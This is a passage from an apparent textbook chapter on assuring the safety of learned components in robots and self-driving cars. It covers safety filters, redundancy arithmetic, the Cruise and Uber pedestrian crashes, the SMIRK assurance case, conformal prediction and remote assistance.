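If the toddler might run toward the robot at 1.5 m/s, the margin can shrink at $u + 1.5$, and the condition becomes $u \le d - 2$. At a distance of 1.5 m, the highest allowed speed is −0.5 m/s, so the robot has to back away. A filter whose equations left out the toddler's speed would let the robot drive forward at up to 1 m/s from the same spot. Assumptions about other people therefore enter through the equations of motion, usually as a maximum speed or a predicted path. There may be no acceptable command, for example when a sofa is right behind the robot.

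The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A more realistic margin subtracts the braking distance, giving $h = d - 0.5 - v^2/2b$ for a robot moving at speed $v$ that can brake at rate $b$. Sensing errors are harder to account for. If the camera overestimates the distance by 0.3 m, the robot stops 0.2 m from the toddler instead of 0.5 m. Engineers can add a margin for an error of known size, but no margin helps if the camera fails to detect the toddler.

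He and colleagues object to relying on barrier functions and reachable sets because both require explicit assumptions about the surroundings. They also say that proofs of safety in every possible scenario become very conservative and require a lot of computation for complex systems. They would rather prove a statistical claim. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if scenario $x$ ends unsafely and 0 if it doesn't. A deterministic proof requires $f(x) = 0$ in every scenario, whereas they require only that its average over realistic scenarios stay below a chosen threshold. The statistical approach suits a robotaxi as a whole better, though it replaces assumptions about how people move with an assumption about how often each scenario occurs. A team can combine the two approaches by filtering the harms for which it has equations and estimating the rest statistically.

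Filters also take work to build. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* implements the design around learned components in two applications and emphasises that engineers must design a new switching rule for each use. That is manageable for a car that mostly needs to avoid hitting things. A household robot that cooks, carries and cleans would need many such rules, including some for hazards like the metal bowl.

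### Redundancy and its limit

If one detector might miss a pedestrian, an obvious remedy is to add a second. If each detector has a $10^{-4}$ chance of failing in a given hour and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is $10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would then have a double failure about once every 27 years.

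If 5 percent of failures have a cause that affects both channels, the chance of a double failure is at least $0.05 \times 10^{-4} = 5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 500 times higher. The same fleet would have a double failure every 20 days. A third channel vulnerable to the same causes would hardly help, because the shared failures would remain. To get back to roughly $10^{-8}$, the engineers would have to reduce the shared portion from 5 percent to about 0.01 percent.

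Two channels can fail together if they share a power supply, a dirty windscreen or an incorrect map. Learned components can also fail together if they share training data. For example, two networks trained on the same images may both fail to detect people in yellow clothing because the images included too few of them. Channels that rely on different physics, such as a camera and a radar, are less likely to fail together, but heavy rain can degrade both.

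RSS depends on this arithmetic too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a fatality probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour of driving. They say that proving this directly would take about a billion hours of data, but that about 100,000 hours are enough if at least two independent subsystems detect each object. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours, two independent ones will err together about once in a billion hours. If 5 percent of those errors are shared, the rate is more than a thousand times their target. The proof about following distances would still be valid, but it would no longer support the claim about fatalities.

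If either of two redundant channels can trigger the brakes, the car also brakes for the false alarms of both, even when the channels are independent. In a fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day, two channels that each raise a false alarm once in 100 hours would cause about 200 needless stops a day, and at each stop the car behind could hit the braking car.

### Falling back

When a checker rejects the planner's command or a sensor fails, the machine needs a fallback. Robotaxi developers usually arrange fallbacks in tiers according to how much the vehicle can still do. A report released by Cruise (2024) describes five such tiers. Cruise was a robotaxi company, mostly owned by General Motors, that operated in San Francisco.

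| Degraded state | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | A harmless malfunction | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| DS2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Completes the trip, under tighter limits if needed, and returns for repair |
| DS3 | A malfunction that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over to the roadside |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the primary driving system | Slows gradually on the secondary system and steers clear of places like intersections |
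| DS5 | Total loss of the primary driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

States DS3 to DS5 end in a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that SAE J3016, which defines the term, doesn't require the risk to be the lowest available, despite the word "minimal". A two-legged robot may not have a stable way to stop, since it falls over when its power is cut.

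The tiers are sorted by how well the car still works, so choosing the right one requires diagnosing the car's condition accurately. Choosing a safe manoeuvre also requires knowing what is around the car, and after a collision the system may be wrong about that.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside was waiting at a red light in downtown San Francisco, next to a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars drove toward the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A pedestrian stepped into that crosswalk against her signal. The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent later investigated the crash for Cruise, and Koopman combined their findings into a single timeline. The times below are relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her.

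| Time (seconds) | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is doing 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has accelerated to 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends a braking command at 19.1 mph. |
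| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops. |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again with her underneath. |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

The robotaxi accelerated while the pedestrian was in its lane because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. That prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. The software also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but it compared each path only with the robotaxi's own route, not with the other path.

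Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, but Exponent's own timings make that hard to accept. The robotaxi was roughly 23 metres from the point of contact when the Nissan hit her. At under 18 mph, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² stops in about 14 metres. Exponent's argument is stronger for human drivers, who typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

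One part of the design worked roughly as a checker should. The perception software no longer recognized the pedestrian as a pedestrian, but it still detected that something occupied the road ahead, and this triggered the braking. The braking came too late to reduce the speed at impact much.

The car dragged the pedestrian because of its fallback behaviour. After detecting a collision, the software used tracking data from just before the impact to determine which part of the car had been hit. The car's body hid all of the pedestrian from the lidar except one raised leg, bent toward the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. It therefore tried to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying put, as it would have after a frontal impact. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on to look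 for an acceptable place to stop.

The car thus chose its response to the crash using the same tracking that had failed beforehand. A separate monitor, which compared wheel speeds, cut the manoeuvre short. The pedestrian's legs were obstructing a rear wheel, so the wheel speeds no longer matched, and the car entered a degraded state and stopped. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Nobody had designed that monitor to find a person under the car. A side camera had her lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

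Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash, which makes the failure a functional insufficiency in the sense of ISO 21448. It also acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and not driven on without checking. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for one of Cruise's remote assistants, who connected within five seconds, by which time the car was already moving. He suspects that Cruise's designers favoured pulling over because the company had been fiercely criticised for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic. That criticism was legitimate, but a short wait after a collision delays other road users only slightly, and moving a car with a person under it can kill that person. Cruise's eventual software fix would have kept the car stationary.

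### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. That day Cruise briefed the mayor's office, the federal road safety regulator (the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA) and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise staff tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The video played without trouble only in a later meeting with the city's police, fire and transport agencies, and those officials asked about the dragging.

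NHTSA received the full video within hours, but the DMV waited ten days for it. Journalists saw a clip that ended before the dragging. NHTSA later said that Cruise had also left the dragging out of two written crash reports.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, complaining that it had learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. Axios (2024) reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* that chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff.

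Quinn Emanuel blamed the omissions on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. Cruise accepted a much harsher account in November 2024, when the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had agreed to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Claims Journal (2024) reported a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors do not pursue the charge as long as the company keeps to the terms. In a separate consent order, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty, and Cruise amended four crash reports.

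Koopman thinks Cruise's handling of the aftermath, more than the crash, shut down its operations. Cruise's silence about the car's second movement was also a safety problem. Every car in the fleet had the pull-over logic, and Cruise kept the fleet running after the crash because its chief executive considered the event an extremely rare edge case. A regulator that knew about the second movement could have challenged that decision on the first day.

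## Showing that a learned component is fit for its task

A team that relies on a learned detector in a self-driving car needs to know which people it misses, how often and in what conditions, preferably before the car carries passengers. Inspecting the Cruise robotaxi for broken parts, for example, would not have revealed that its software could fail to recognise a pedestrian who had been knocked down.

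*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), describes the University of York's six-stage method for gathering this evidence. The team works out which of the vehicle's safety requirements depend on the learned component, turns them into requirements on the model, collects data, trains the model, verifies it, and installs it in the full system. Each stage produces a written argument with evidence, and the team may return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem.

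Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, took a pedestrian detector through all six stages. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car would reach in under four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and if it finds one the car brakes at full power. The operational design domain is deliberately small, covering only rural roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The work is valuable because they published the code, the data and the failure counts.

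### From "brake for people" to a miss rate

SMIRK's vehicle-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can violate this by missing a pedestrian or by braking unnecessarily ("ghost braking"). Nobody can test a neural network directly against "imminent collision", so the team translated the requirement into quantities they could count in images.

| Concern | Requirement on the detector |
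|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 93 percent accuracy within 80 m |
| Missed pedestrians at close range | A miss rate of at most 7 percent within 50 m |
| Several misses in a row | At most one miss in five consecutive images, in 99 percent of such sequences |
| Ghost braking | At most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 m |
| Wrong position | An error of at most 50 cm within 80 m |
| Slow detection | At least 10 images per second |

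At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, so the detector has to work at up to roughly 80 metres. Consecutive misses need a limit because seven in a row leave a person undetected for 0.7 seconds, whereas seven scattered over 100 images do little harm.

The percentages have a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues took the 93 percent from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it worked in their simulator. They did not derive it from a tolerable number of injuries, which a developer would have to do for a real car. The requirements also cover only upright people, so they exclude a pedestrian who has already been knocked down, as in the Cruise crash.

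A robotaxi's requirements would have to distinguish lighting and type of pedestrian as well as distance, for example "miss at most 2 percent of images of a child 20 to 40 metres away under street lighting". The number of combinations grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector for 43 kinds of road sign, which has 16,856 combinations when there are seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. They accept that most practical systems can't cover every combination, and ask the team to list the gaps and explain why each is tolerable.

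### Data, training and verification

Training examples largely take the place of a specification, so AMLAS sets requirements for the data too. They concern four properties:

- **Relevance:** the images should resemble what the car will see. Aerial photographs of pedestrians are no use to a camera behind a windscreen.
- **Completeness:** the images should cover the whole operational design domain. SMIRK's had to include every distance from 10 to 100 metres and every walking angle.
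- **Accuracy:** the labels should be right. In one study of retinal scans that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model's errors fell by 30 percent when three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote.
- **Balance:** no important group should be scarce. A model for predicting kidney failure had training data that was 93.6 percent male.

SMIRK's team generated its images with scripts. Eight simulated people each walked or ran through the same 616 scenarios. The developers trained the network on three of these people, a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes, and used two others for their own tests. They reserved a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for the final verification. (The simulator's catalogue had no female road workers and no girls, so the data could not include any.)

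The network was YOLOv5, an off-the-shelf model with about 7.5 million parameters. It gives each detection a confidence score, and the developers had to choose the threshold above which a detection counts. A higher threshold reduces the hazard from false positives but increases the hazard from misses. The developers chose 0.448, which kept false positives within the limit on the development data.

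One company led the training, and a different one then ran the verification. Hawkins and colleagues insist on keeping verification data away from developers, because a developer who has seen a failure can train the model to handle that one image without fixing the underlying weakness. They also want the verification team to look for realistic conditions in which the model fails, such as unusual combinations of fog, ice and an oncoming car in the wrong lane.

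### How an average hides a dangerous failure

Suppose a team compares two pedestrian detectors on the same 10,000 images.

| Group | Images | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 9,000 | 45 | 18 |
| Adults at night | 900 | 27 | 27 |
| Children at night | 100 | 28 | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 85 (0.85%) |

Detector B has the better average, but it misses 40 percent of the children at night. A team that reported only the bottom row would choose B with no reason to suspect a problem. Training can also produce a model like B, since improving performance on the largest group is often the easiest way to lower the total error.

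The usual remedy is to report results for each group separately. Borg and colleagues did this for distance, speed, sex, children, and people partly outside the camera's view. In the last group, the detector missed the pedestrian in 165 of 1,031 images, or 16 percent, although it missed about 0.2 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres overall. People at the edge of the picture include those just stepping into the road.

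### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

While the system is running, out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify inputs unlike the training data. SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct only the kinds of images in its training data, it makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones. If the error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake.

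SMIRK needed this check. On the verification data, the detector produced 330 false positives within 80 metres, about twice the limit, partly because it mistook geometric shapes for people. The check reduced them to 23. It also raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, or about nine extra misses for every false positive removed. (That ratio depends on the test set, in which 97 percent of images contained a pedestrian.) All the extra misses were within 50 metres, and most of them involved one person:

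| Person | Images | Missed without the check | Missed with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Most missed detections of the child happened beyond 80 metres, where the requirements don't apply, but almost all those of the construction worker happened within 50 metres. The training data included no construction workers, which probably explains why the autoencoder classed him as unusual.

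Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement. They identify children as the most troublesome group, but their counts suggest that the construction worker was more troublesome. The overall miss rate within 50 metres was 3.2 percent, below the 7 percent limit. But all three people acted out the same scenarios, so about a third of the 87,000 pedestrian images at that range should show the construction worker, which puts his miss rate at roughly 9 percent. The result for consecutive misses is also doubtful. The requirement as written allows 1 percent of five-image sequences to fail, but the verification used a limit of 3 percent, and the result with the check was 2.3 percent.

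The autoencoder flagged unfamiliar images, as intended. The harm comes from SMIRK's response, which is to treat an unfamiliar-looking person as if no one were there. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single odd image can disable braking for that pedestrian. Borg and colleagues leaned toward not braking because SMIRK assists a human driver, who can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can't do much about sudden ghost braking. A robotaxi has no such driver, so slowing down would usually be the better response to doubt.

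This kind of check can't find a pedestrian the detector has missed, because it examines only the part of the image where the detector has already found someone. The team first tried giving the autoencoder the whole image. That version showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the background obscured the difference between a person and a cone. A real car would probably need one check for the scene and another for each object.

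In the deployment stage, the team ran the complete system through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked in all of them but hit the pedestrian in two, because the person started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The detector responded at the first opportunity both times. All four encounters with the construction worker ended without a collision, but four trials are too few to offset the image results.

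### Conformal prediction

SMIRK's developers tuned the autoencoder's threshold on their own data, which gave no guarantee about later errors. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold with such a guarantee.

Suppose a detector estimates how far away a pedestrian is, and the planner needs to know how wrong that estimate might be. The team runs the detector on 99 calibration images that it did not use for training, measures the error in each, and sorts the errors by size. For 95 percent coverage it takes the 95th smallest. If that is 0.8 metres, the detector reports every later distance as plus or minus 0.8 metres. With $n$ calibration images and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the margin $q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest error, and

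$$P(|\text{true distance} - \text{estimate}| \le q) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The proof relies only on ranking the error on a new image together with the 99 old errors. If the new image is no different in kind from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 95 in 100 chance of being within the margin. The argument works for any network, though a poor detector gets a wide margin.

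The condition "no different in kind" is called exchangeability. It means that every ordering of the 100 images was equally likely beforehand. Consecutive frames from one video generally violate it, and 99 frames of the same pedestrian are closer to one independent observation than to 99.

A change in the environment also violates it. Suppose the team calibrates in dry weather, and fog later doubles every error. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the 0.8-metre margin now covers only about 67 percent of cases. The detector still reports plus or minus 0.8 metres, and nothing in the calculation reveals the change. An out-of-distribution check might detect the fog, but SMIRK's results show that such checks can perform unevenly.

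Even without any change, the guarantee covers only the average. If 5 percent of images are taken at night, coverage could be 97.5 percent by day and 47.5 percent at night and still average 95 percent. Calibrating each group separately solves this, provided the team knows which groups matter and has enough images of each.

The guarantee is also hard to extend to rare failures. A finite margin at error rate $\alpha$ requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration examples. He et al. cite one failure per 10,000 items as a threshold for deploying manipulation robots at scale. A conformal margin at that error rate would need at least 9,999 examples, all representative of the places where the robots will work. At ordinary coverage levels such as 95 percent, conformal prediction is better suited to deciding when a planner should be cautious than to proving that a car is safe.

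### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

AMLAS is guidance for any industry. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), connects the assurance of learned components to the rest of automotive safety engineering. It applies to series-production vehicles other than mopeds and covers hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", such as a detector missing a pedestrian when nothing has broken.

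The ISO document's most useful addition may be that it treats the dataset as an engineered part with its own life cycle. It has separate subclauses for a dataset's safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. A safety analysis of SMIRK's training data could have covered what would happen if the data contained no construction workers. The document also has provisions for after deployment, which include collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and validating and approving a model again after retraining.

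The document does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail, so a team still has to choose and defend its own miss rates. It is also likely to change, since by February 2026 ISO had marked it for revision.

### When there is no detector to test

Most of SMIRK's requirements apply to the boxes that its detector draws around pedestrians. End-to-end driving networks and vision-language-action models (VLAs) may not produce such boxes, in which case a limit of 7 percent on missed pedestrians has no output to apply to.

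Measuring whether the car brakes is closer to what matters than scoring images, but each test provides much less information. SMIRK's verification scored more than 150,000 pedestrian images within 80 metres, while its main system tests with pedestrians gave 25 results. A car can also pass a test by stopping for the wrong reason, such as a shadow that happened to fall near the pedestrian.

Developers can instead train the network to produce an object list or a commentary alongside its actions. SimLingo, a driving VLA, describes the traffic situation in words. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) says such explanations increase passengers' sense of safety. They are weaker as evidence, because a network can correctly describe a pedestrian and still fail to brake. The paper also proposes safety-case patterns for these models, since a passenger's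 instruction to reverse or overtake creates hazards that earlier approaches did not address.

The data requirements also become harder to check. AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, in which each training example has a correct answer. For example, a reviewer can see whether a box drawn around a pedestrian fits. If the example is a person's arm movement while picking up a mug, many other movements would have been equally good, and a slightly dangerous one may look fine.

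Retraining causes the greatest practical difficulty. When a team replaces a separate pedestrian detector, it can repeat the detector's tests and then check the components that use its output. In a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the same parameters serve every task, so extra training on loading a dishwasher could change how the robot hands someone a knife. Retesting a household robot on 200 tasks after an update, with 50 three-minute trials per task, would take 500 hours of robot time. Even if the robot succeeded in all 50 trials of a task, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its failure rate for that task would be nearly 6 percent.

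A robot maker may not control when the model changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and can update without notice. Their paper covers AI systems in general, but a robot that calls a remote VLA would have the same problem. Storing a fixed copy of the model on the robot would avoid it, but the robot would then miss the other company's fixes.

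Conformal prediction can help monitor a VLA while it works. Suppose the robot generates several possible next movements at each step and measures how much they disagree. The team records the highest disagreement in each of 99 successful runs and sets an alarm to trigger above the 95th smallest value. If later successful runs are exchangeable with those 99, the alarm will interrupt at most 5 percent of them. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of failures. For example, it would not trigger if the generated movements all reached for the wrong mug in the same way. To limit missed failures with the same method, the team would have to calibrate on failed runs, which are expensive to collect and dangerous to stage when the task involves a knife or boiling water.

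## The people a system depends on: safety drivers, remote assistants and users

When an alarm stops a robot, a person usually has to decide what it should do next. Developers also rely on people to catch errors that set off no alarm. The main example is the safety driver, who sits at the wheel of a test car and takes over if the software goes wrong. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, and they tend to get worse as the software improves.

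### Why people stop watching

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. When an automated system nearly always works, people also have a reason to look elsewhere. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people did two tasks by hand while an automated system monitored a set of gauges. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

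Psychologists call this automation complacency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also notes that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails.

Testing can become more dangerous as the software improves if the safety driver pays less attention. Suppose a hypothetical test car makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and its safety driver catches 99 percent of them. One error gets through every 10,000 miles. The developer then improves the software until it errs only every 1,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches 80 percent. Now one error gets through every 5,000 miles, twice as often as before.

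People also need time to take over, even after a warning. Earlier in the trip that the NTSB investigated, the car sounded an alert that it was about to hand back control, and the safety driver took three seconds to respond. At 45 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in that time.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car, a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system, was approaching at about 45 mph with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her.

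| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
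| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been and predicted her path from the new label alone. It treated unknown objects as stationary and usually predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, so it repeatedly failed to detect that something was moving steadily toward the car's path. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for the possibility that a pedestrian might intend to cross away from a crosswalk. A simple checker that tracked any solid object, whatever its label, could have avoided much of this problem.

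The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the system to hold back emergency braking for one second while the software verified the hazard or the safety driver took over. Nothing alerted the driver when this second began. When it ended, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

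Removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the collision, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. By rough arithmetic, a car that braked immediately would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph under that limit, and at less than 25 mph under the limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash. To avoid her entirely, the software needed to predict her path earlier.

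The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo, but a British test centre also re-created the crash with a dummy and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber resolved the conflict after the crash, changing its radar frequencies and keeping Volvo's system on.

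With both braking systems out of action, avoiding the crash depended on Vasquez. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and back up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

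Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this, saying that she was reading a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). If so, Uber's role looks worse, because the company's own software would have been distracting her from the road.

### What Uber had left to one person

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, who used a tablet for the recording. Uber said this let it run more cars. The change also left no colleague in the car to help watch the road or to notice that the driver was watching a television show.

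Uber could also have supervised its drivers through the camera that faced them in every car, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Finding so many violations in so few checks gave the company good reason to treat distraction as a hazard of the test program and redesign the job.

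Nobody at Uber's self-driving division had that responsibility. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations covered the role without experience in safety management. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. (It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine.)

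An Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (WAMC, 2019), which had settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019), but prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. She had neglected her job, but her case is also close to what Koopman means by a moral crumple zone, since the company had removed the other protections and left her to take the blame.

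When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerted the driver and reported to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. These measures are designed for drivers whose attention will lapse, which is a sounder approach than relying on a rule against phones.

### How remote assistance works

A robotaxi has no safety driver, but it can ask for help. The details vary by company, and a typical request goes roughly like this:

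1. The car meets something it cannot resolve, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request.
2. An assistant connects and looks at the scene through the car's cameras.
3. The assistant answers a question, suggests a route, or approves one that the car has proposed.
4. The car checks the suggestion against its own sensor data, then follows, adjusts, delays or rejects it.

A vehicle has to stay safe while it waits for a remote assistant to respond. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers one of the company's driverless trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility says in its reply to the same inquiry that its assistants can approve choices outside the car's pre-approved driving behaviour but have no access to steering, brakes or speed.

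Both letters were replies to questions that Senator Edward Markey sent to seven companies in February 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, compiles the replies. One-way latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant.

| Company | One-way latency | Other disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from overseas | Half its assistants are overseas and need only a local driving licence |
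| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | All assistants are in Ann Arbor, Michigan |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No assistants overseas |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Usually has a person in the car |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | No assistants overseas |
| Aurora | Not given | Assistants are in Texas and Pennsylvania |
| Tesla | Not given | Staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph |

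Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, as Andrew J. Hawkins of The Verge reported. A separate US-based team handles crashes and other incidents. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only that team can move a stopped vehicle.

Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The delay matters less if the car does its own steering and braking. If the delay is 250 milliseconds each way, a crossing car at 30 mph moves almost 7 metres before even an instant reply from an assistant could arrive. A real reply takes longer because the assistant has to look and think. An assistant can therefore say whether a lane is closed, but the car has to decide when it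 is safe to pull out.

A more useful figure would be how long a person takes to start helping a car. Markey asked for it, but the latencies in the report mostly describe the network. All seven companies also refused to say how often their cars request help. May Mobility argued that the companies' numbers aren't comparable and could mislead. That is a fair concern, but it calls for defining the measure carefully rather than publishing nothing.

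### Koopman's three questions

Koopman considers the ability to request help sensible for any machine that will meet unfamiliar situations. He asks what happens if the machine fails to request it, cannot stay safe while it waits, or gets wrong advice.

A car will not request help if its software is wrong but has high confidence. Uber's software, for example, repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg but did not treat the changes as a sign of uncertainty. Waymo says its remote assistants do not passively watch live video, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*. This spares them monotonous monitoring, which people do badly, but it also means they are unlikely to notice a car that needs help and hasn't requested it. The car's own checks therefore have to trigger the request. These include out-of-distribution detectors,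 which performed unevenly in SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system.

Waiting for help becomes dangerous when the car has stopped in a bad place or when many cars need help at the same time. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo vehicles stalled in the streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant, and that a surge in these requests had caused delays.

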